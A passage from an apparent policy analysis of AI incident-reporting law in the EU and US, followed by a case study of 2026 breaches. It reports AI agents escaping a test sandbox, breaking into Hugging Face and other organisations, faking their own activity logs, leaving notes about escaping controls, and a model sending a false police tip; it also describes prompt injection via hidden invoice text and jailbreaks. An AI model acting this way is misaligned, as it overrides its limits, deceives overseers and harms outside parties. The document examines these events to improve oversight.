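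These cases are also few, and two of the most instructive come from one agency under different leaders, so they cannot show how regulators usually decide. But they show that an agency can order changes to a product while the attacker is still unknown, as the FDA did, or before any attacker exists, as NHTSA in effect did with the Jeep. A developer that releases a new version every week could face far more such decisions than a carmaker, and no regulator has the staff to open a formal inquiry into each patch.

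## Which AI failures the law requires to be reported

The company that makes or runs an AI system usually learns of a flaw before the regulator does. Whether it must report the flaw depends on how a law defines a reportable event. Some definitions cover only events that involve an attacker. Others apply as soon as a certain kind of harm has happened, and a few also cover near misses. The company may have only a day or two to work out which definitions apply, before anyone knows what caused the failure.

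Few of these definitions come from laws about AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). California's law took effect in January 2026. An adversarial failure is therefore at least as likely to fall under an older law on cybersecurity, cars, medical devices or disclosure to investors.

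### Definitions that mention an attacker

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices and the software people install on them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, including those they sold before that date. A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability*, an unofficial guide to the term, this includes breaches that affect people other than the product's users, which could include a pedestrian.

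According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and, except in unusual circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

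This attacker condition requires the manufacturer to have good evidence that somebody attacked, but not to know who it was. Hidden text with a stranger's account number should be enough. A demonstration by well-meaning researchers is not, so a manufacturer might not have to report a flaw like the one in the Jeep until a criminal used it. The manufacturer could still report it voluntarily, since anyone may notify the authorities of any vulnerability or threat, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary.

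Prompt injection probably counts as exploiting a vulnerability. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in AI agents that already have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, which let a malicious email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. But the reporting timetable is designed for flaws that somebody will eventually repair. A developer that can block one wording of an injection but not the next has to decide whether the block counts as a corrective measure, and whether the next wording is a new vulnerability or the old one.

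The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, even if no attacker was involved. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts. One of the law's examples is an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates, and poisoned training data on a developer's servers seems a close equivalent. A robot that misreads a rusty sign fits the definition poorly, because the error doesn't affect the robot's ability to protect its data and functions.

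American definitions tend to refer to a lack of permission where the EU's refer to a malicious actor. The US statute on the security of federal agencies' computers defines an incident partly as an occurrence that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". Under the rest of the definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in their October guidance, an occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. An employee's emailing of a confidential file to the wrong address therefore counts, even though it isn't an attack. The same mistake by an AI agent probably counts too, if the agency's policies cover agents. An agency with thorough policies may therefore have more reportable incidents than one with less thorough policies.

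In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents publicly. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company must disclose it within four business days of concluding that it is material. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The SEC explained when it adopted the rule that an accident, such as a company exposing its customers' data by mistake, can be unauthorized even if nobody has confirmed any malicious activity.

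On the SEC's reading, a listed company could have to disclose an AI agent's mistake. The loss would have to be large, and the mistake would have to fit the definition of a reportable incident, which concerns systems and information. An agent that pays the wrong account loses the company money but may not endanger its information, so the mistake might not meet the definition.

### A question about malice

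The EU's NIS2 Directive covers larger organisations in energy, transport, health, cloud computing and other important sectors. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a computer system's services. Organisations must report significant incidents, such as those that could severely disrupt the service or cause considerable damage to other people. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

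An organisation has to report whether or not it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, but its early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether it does. This approach is sensible because a security team can warn others at once if the organisation suspects an attack, while an organisation that does not know can say so and give the likely cause in the final report.

The detailed EU rules for cloud providers are less neutral between attacks and accidents. If a provider suspects that a malicious action has compromised its customers' data, the incident is significant however few customers it affects. An accidental compromise is significant on this ground only if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The lower threshold for suspected attacks is reasonable because an attacker can quickly repeat a success, but it also means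 that a provider that does not look for signs of an attack will have fewer incidents to report.

Data protection law covers both accidents and attacks. The General Data Protection Regulation defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The organisation must notify the authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the workshop's purchasing agent sent a list of customers to a stranger, the workshop might have to report it whether the agent made an error or an attacker manipulated it. The duty applies only to personal data, so the workshop would not have to report under this law if the agent sent the stranger 4,000 euros.

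### The AI Act's serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

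The definition does not mention attackers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A robot that misreads a sign has misclassified it, whether the cause is an attacker's stickers or rust. The draft also counts temporary impairment of a body structure as serious harm to health, so a broken wrist would qualify.

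The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The provider (the Act's word for the developer) must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement across member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first. This works well for adversarial failures, because the provider has to link the harm to the system but can explain the system's error later.

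The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance says such changes may include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying logs. This rule would help preserve evidence that an unannounced patch would destroy. The provider does not need permission to make the change, so it should still be able to fix a dangerous flaw quickly. Keeping evidence for long enough is harder. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but does not specify records of an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory. An attacker who poisons that memory gradually might go unnoticed for longer than six months.

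One paragraph of the draft guidance could still make reporting depend on the cause of the failure. It limits the duty to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" by the system's users. A failure caused by stickers on a sign would stay reportable, because the person who put them there is not using the robot. But a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is a user, and the provider could argue that an elaborate jailbreak was unexpected. This argument is weak, since NIST has told the industry to expect successful attacks, but the provider is the first to judge it, and if the provider accepts it, an authority may never hear of the incident.

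The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover near misses. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, the legislature defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, although the Act otherwise regulates possible harm. A manufacturer whose robots had stopped just short of hitting ten pedestrians at the same crossing would have no serious incident to report.

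The duty is also narrower for some systems, because a provider with an equivalent reporting duty elsewhere in EU law has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The draft guidance treats NIS2 and a directive on the resilience of critical services as equivalent for AI that manages water, gas, electricity and road traffic. The equivalence is doubtful. If an AI system at a waterworks misjudged a chemical dose and made people ill, this would plainly be serious harm to health. But if the data stayed intact and the water kept flowing, the company would first have to decide under NIS2 whether the "integrity" of its service had suffered.

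### Which parts of the AI Act apply yet

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers no systems before December 2027. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed provisions include the article that determines which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this interpretation, since its August 2026 entry lists the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, prohibited uses, transparency and AI literacy, but not for high-risk systems.

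The July amendment also changed the rules for the delivery robot by moving machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 73 and the resilience requirements of Article 15, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements that reflect those provisions to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the manufacturer will have a more general duty, starting on 20 January 2027, to inform the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that its machine breaches the Machinery Regulation and presents a risk. This duty applies whether or not the machine was attacked, but it relies on the manufacturer to conclude that its own product breaks the rules.

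Article 55 of the Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Since August 2025, these developers have had to document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code therefore covers both accidents and attacks, and an attack can be reportable before it has injured anyone.

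The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers need an assurance of this kind because an honest report of a prompt injection describes exactly how an outsider made their product fail.

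### Medical devices and car crashes in the United States

The FDA's rule for medical devices is the oldest of the cause-neutral rules and in some ways the best suited to AI. It requires manufacturers to report information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one "if the malfunction were to recur". A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to meet specifications. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they need to act urgently to prevent a serious risk to the public.

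Suppose somebody alters a scan so that an AI program misses a tumour, but a radiologist notices before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the failure if it would probably injure someone if it happened again. The manufacturer does not have to estimate how often that will be. This matters because a one-in-a-million error looks unimportant in accident statistics, but an attacker may learn to produce it at will. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database, with a warning that a report does not prove the device caused the harm.

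The road-safety agency NHTSA also requires crash reports regardless of who was to blame. Under an order first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Serious crashes include those in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, or a pedestrian is hit. NHTSA publishes the data with some details removed. Although it treated car thefts as a police matter, NHTSA will therefore receive the same report whether a driverless taxi crashed after misreading a sign because of stickers or because of rust. But the order doesn't require a report if there is no crash, and it covers only motor vehicles for public roads, which probably excludes a small pavement robot.

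### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
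- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; and
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a reportable incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, and New York's will give developers only 72 hours to report.

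Only the category on model weights requires an unauthorised actor, and neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak accesses or changes the weights. If hidden text makes a frontier model injure one person, the nearest category is loss of control, which the statute does not define. An agent that obeys a stranger is outside its developer's control but under the stranger's, and a developer could use that ambiguity to avoid reporting. The category on deception does not require an injury, and its wording does not exclude a model that deceives its developer because it followed instructions in hidden text.

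Arnold and Llerena object that three of the categories require actual harm and that the deception category has several conditions, all open to dispute. Determining whether a model deceived anyone may require the information that the report should supply. In their view, reporting is meant to produce that information, and a law should not require the developer to have it first. The same objection applies to conditions about whether there was an attacker, since evidence of an attack may take weeks to find or may have disappeared.

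### The October guidance on control incidents

By contrast, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's controls, but an attacker's involvement can exclude an event from the definition. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to deployers. An event can count even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. Examples include operating physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and carrying out unauthorised financial transactions.

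Only "uninstructed" actions can be the primary cause of a control incident, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection or an intentional backdoor. Hoefer (2026) defends this distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A jailbroken system and an agent that crosses a boundary by itself can produce similar headlines, but nobody told the agent to do it. The distinction helps researchers measure how often agents exceed their instructions, because including hijacked agents would distort the count.

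It is less useful on the first day of an investigation, when the operator may not know whether the agent read a malicious instruction. Some events also fall on both sides. Suppose hidden text tells an agent to pay a stranger, but a person has to confirm payments to new accounts, and the agent forges the confirmation. The text directed the payment but not the forgery, so the forgery could still be the primary cause of a control incident. The definition does not deal with this possibility.

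The classification has limited consequences for now, because the guidance is voluntary and a prompt injection can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices, from limiting an agent's access before an incident to notifying the government and sharing information publicly afterwards. They define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Hoefer says that the agencies have created channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses, and that a White House task force is designing a broader process that includes hacks and jailbreaks. Hoefer also warns that a candid report may help a plaintiff or prosecutor, which gives companies a reason to prefer the classification that requires them to write less.

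### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Attacker condition | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a flaw | Yes | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CSIRT and ENISA | Manufacturer informs affected users | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Harm or possible harm to a product's security | No, but the form covers suspected malice | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CSIRT and ENISA | Manufacturer informs affected users | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |
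| US federal agencies' incidents | Risk to data or systems "without lawful authority", or breach of law or policy | Only in part of the definition | Seven days to Congress for major incidents | CISA and, for major incidents, Congress | Mostly confidential | In force |
| SEC rule | Material "unauthorized occurrence" | No, on the SEC's reading | Four business days after finding it material | Investors | Public | Adopted in 2023 |
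| NIS2 | Significant compromise of data or services | No, but the form covers suspected malice | 24 hours, then 72 hours | CSIRT or national authority | Usually confidential | National laws due since October 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No general publication | Formally applies; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
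| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a powerful general-purpose model | No | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No general publication | Applies since August 2025 |
| FDA device reports | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | No | 30 days, or 5 working days | FDA | Mostly public | In force |
| NHTSA crash order | Serious crash with automation in use | No | Five days | NHTSA | Public, with details removed | Amended in 2025 |
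| California SB 53 | Any of four critical safety incidents | Only for access to weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an authority if urgent | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | In force; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | "Uninstructed" actions that breach controls | Requires that no attacker directed the action | None binding | The three agencies | Encourages public sharing | Voluntary |

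### The payment and robot cases

Suppose both running cases happen in the EU in December 2026. The furniture workshop has no duty to report its lost 4,000 euros, because NIS2 covers makers of machinery, cars and electronics but not furniture makers. The bank carried out a valid instruction on systems that worked normally, so it has no incident of its own to report either.

The software company's duty to report depends on how it supplied the purchasing agent. If it sold the agent as a program to install on the workshop's computer, the hidden text is good evidence that a malicious actor exploited a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act then requires the company to send a warning within 24 hours of finding out, even if the bank blocked the transfer, because the duty doesn't depend on a loss. If nobody finds any tampering, the company has no duty to report under the Act. If the agent runs only on the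 company's own servers, the Act generally does not apply, even if the fraudster admits to planting the text. A large enough company might then have to report as a cloud provider under NIS2, but it could argue that no one had compromised its data and that the agent had only followed a false invoice.

In the robot case, the Cyber Resilience Act arguably covers the stickers, since they exploit a weakness in a connected product. The manufacturer may reply that nobody gained access to the robot. The argument for reporting is good if the culprit has confessed, but weaker if the only evidence is an odd pattern that fools the robot in tests. There is no duty to report the accident if a rusty sign caused it, even though the pedestrian suffers the same broken wrist. The other rows in the next table show how American rules would handle similar failures in a car and a medical device.

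| Failure | Known attacker | Unknown attacker | No tampering found | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed purchasing agent, EU | 24 hours | 24 hours | No duty | Only with evidence of an attack |
| Purchasing agent on the developer's servers, EU | Perhaps, under NIS2 | Perhaps, under NIS2 | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| Delivery robot, EU | Arguably 24 hours | Arguably 24 hours | No duty | Only with evidence of an attack |
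| Driverless car that hits a pedestrian, US | Five days | Five days | Five days | No duty |
| AI medical device, US | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days if a repeat would probably cause serious injury |

Of the EU's two main rules, the Cyber Resilience Act requires attacks to be reported even if they do no harm, but it doesn't cover accidents that injure someone. Article 73 of the AI Act will cover those accidents but not harmless attacks, once there are systems it applies to. Only the FDA's rule covers near misses even when there is no evidence of an attack.

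### Failures that nobody has to report

The largest gap in reporting is small financial losses, which can add up. Suppose ordinary errors by an online purchasing agent cost 1,000 customers 4,000 euros each. The total loss is 4 million euros, even if these customers are less than 5% of the agent's users. The EU's rules for cloud providers let incidents count together if they have the same apparent root cause and happen at least twice in six months. But the financial threshold, the lower of 500,000 euros and 5% of annual turnover, applies to the provider's own direct loss, which includes compensation to customers. Refunding customers may therefore oblige a developer to report errors that it might not otherwise have to report.

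A jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions can also go unreported until somebody uses them. California's law requires a report only after injury or enormous damage, unless the model deceived its developer, and Article 55 requires one only after serious harm or a serious security breach. The Cyber Resilience Act would require evidence of a malicious actor, which is hard to obtain when the user is a paying customer who may only have been curious. A developer that discovers poisoned training data before releasing a model may likewise not have to report it, because the flaw has not yet harmed anyone.

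A company with a duty to report a failure may never learn of it. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploited flaw. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, but an AI purchasing agent that handles invoices is unlikely to be high-risk. If the workshop throws the invoice away and blames the bank, the software company will not know there was a failure to report.

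## The 2026 breaches by AI agents as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its systems. The intruder was a large group of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, but they got out. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

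No person designed an input to cause the breach, so it is not an adversarial failure in the strict sense. It is still a good test of the reporting rules, because officials who apply an attacker condition would have to decide whether an attack without a human attacker meets it.

### What each company saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a security event. The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered the models it offers to the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It could tell that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but not whose agent it was. The company considered two explanations, a jailbroken commercial model and an open model without restrictions, and under either one it would have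 been reasonable to suspect a human criminal.

While investigating the breach, Hugging Face gave its logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Staff instead used an open model on the company's own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A smaller company without such a model ready might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

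Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and the other was a more capable research prototype. Both were running with some safeguards off so that the test would show their full abilities. By OpenAI's account, the models had gone to extreme lengths to solve a narrow problem, which makes the breach a malfunction and therefore a safety event. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

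OpenAI also treated the breach as a security event. It published the announcement under the heading of security and called the breach a cyber incident. Its later technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). In the report, OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. The company is writing a procedure that specifies which teams must respond and who may stop a test.

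The two companies identified the intruder only by comparing records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged other activity inside the company's network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This kind of attribution worked because both companies wanted an answer, whereas a criminal running the same agents would not have contacted Hugging Face.

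| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, repair it and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement |
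| 19 July | A further alarm starts the investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research prototype |

The events of early July illustrate what can go wrong when a company treats misbehaviour as a software flaw. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's staff found the compromised service, took it offline, blocked the weakness and reported it to the vendor. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and they soon found a different flaw to exploit, because the repair had not changed their tendency to look for flaws. OpenAI says the managers in charge of incident response did not know at the time how much the agents were communicating with one another. It also accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.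 These were near misses in the ordinary sense, and probably no law required the company to report them.

Communication between the agents also makes it harder to tell whether anyone instructed them. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to some test tasks being impossible, the models persisting for a long time, and messages from other agents leading them away from their goal. Mission Local, citing an independent review, reported that about 1,200 agents found these messages and 700 joined the attack. An agent led astray by such messages resembles one that has read a prompt injection, except that another agent wrote the text. The breach would probably count as a control incident under the American guidance of October 2026, but somebody would have to decide whether another agent can be the kind of adversarial source that the guidance excludes.

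### California's finding

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The spokesperson was right about the law, but "cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" is a strange description of an event in which a developer's own models escaped from a test.

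Only SB 53's category on deception could apply, because the other three require injury or enormous damage. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the breach met that category's conditions. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide it. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking on set tasks. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since the breach had injured nobody and cost relatively little.

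KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead interpreted the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena have the better argument, because the test measured whether models could break into a practice target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

Some of the missing evidence appeared after the hearing, in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had given access, published their review. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding is directly relevant to whether the models used deception, but it does not settle whether the deception was aimed at OpenAI's monitoring or whether catastrophic risk had increased. The Office of Emergency Services had stated its conclusion before some of the most relevant facts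 were public. Requiring an early report and later updates would have suited the case better than a single decision about whether the event qualified.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. On 24 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, had asked for a stronger one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

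### The notice to the EU AI Office

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It had done so by 8 September, when *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed the filing. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to file.

The argument against a duty to report rests on the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach caused none of the harms the definition lists. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype, which did most of the damage, and a company could also argue that duties for models on the market do not cover one that exists only in its laboratory. That argument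 is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, since customers were already using a version of it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues instead that this breach was reportable, although future ones may not be. The definition of a serious incident can support that view. The agents copied private code and credentials, which might count as serious harm to property if property includes data. If they had also obtained personal data, the breach might have infringed EU law that protects a fundamental right. The voluntary code of practice for developers also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a company that had signed it would find it awkward to argue that such breaches are never serious incidents.

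Judging only by the Act's wording, the argument against a duty to report seems slightly stronger, because it does not depend on a broad meaning of "property" or on personal data that nobody has shown to be involved. But the uncertainty is itself a problem, because a company that believes it is volunteering information can choose what to include and when to send it. OpenAI made no formal report of a separate incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also noted that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

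The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

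Fischer and Presta call the AI Office's request for information an investigation. It is at least an inquiry, but it is not a finding that a company broke the law. It does show that an authority can make progress without first deciding whether the original report was compulsory. The AI Office could ask questions because it already supervises these developers, and it knew what to ask about because both companies had published accounts.

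The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws depends on evidence of a malicious actor, which would have made this case harder. The duty began in September, two months too late to apply. Suppose it had already been in force, and a software maker had learned that a flaw in its product had been used in the breaches. On 16 July, the maker would have had good evidence of a malicious actor, because Hugging Face was describing an unknown intruder. After 21 July, it could have argued that no malicious actor had ever been involved, even though the flaw was just as dangerous to its other customers as before.

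### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general could take up the case without a reportable incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 August that 15 of them had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, specifically including any notes its agent had left for "future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. Making this demand early was useful because routine updates can destroy such evidence. OpenAI says it had already moved the research models into restricted storage.

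*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, accuses OpenAI of releasing an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had not released the model to anyone. Lawmakers who think it was released may write rules that apply only from release onward. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover models that companies use only internally, since these are often more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

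CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition and seeking civil penalties and court-ordered changes to its business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). California sued over the breach about three months after a state official had said that it was not reportable. The two positions are consistent because nuisance and unfair competition are broad legal categories that do not depend on a list of incidents, whereas SB 53 has a short list of reportable incidents.

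The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI tested models the company knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state thus treats the breach as a failure of the company's precautions, as a safety regulator would, although it uses the word "cyberattack" throughout. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but a widely identified problem is also easier to foresee.

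The two sides also disagree about when OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents. According to the complaint, the company claims to have learned this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the discovery from the company's own alarm on 19 July. Both versions can be partly right, because the alarm showed OpenAI that agents were misbehaving, but it learned who the victim was from its exchange with Hugging Face. A dated report to an authority in July would have left less room for this dispute. The suit also raises the general question of who pays when nobody intended the harm, which a court has yet to decide.

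### Medicare, Gemini and Anthropic

One of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Companies often report late because they want to explain the cause of an event first. A duty to send a short initial notice would avoid this delay.

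Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google, the laboratory and the three companies could each easily have assumed that one of the others would announce it.

Anthropic published a detailed report on its own incidents, including access to three outside organisations. In October 2026 it disclosed further cases, involving visa forms and a false tip to the police. A definition based on cybersecurity would probably not cover the false tip, because such a tip can send officers to an innocent person's door without any breach of a computer system. The AI Act's definition would cover it only if it led to one of the listed harms.

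| Incident | Recipient and timing | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim on 20 July 2026, the public a day later, the EU AI Office by early September | Direct contact, public statement, report to the regulator |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government, a month after discovery | Email to a general inbox |
| Gemini | The public, after nearly two months | Answer to a newspaper's question |
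| Anthropic, access to three organisations | The public and the EU AI Office | The company's own report and voluntary documents |
| Anthropic, visa forms and police tip | The public, in October 2026 | The company's own disclosure |

None of these companies was clearly required to report. Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law plainly requires reporting, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois. A single event is enough to expose such a gap if most people would want it reported and an official says that the law does not cover it.

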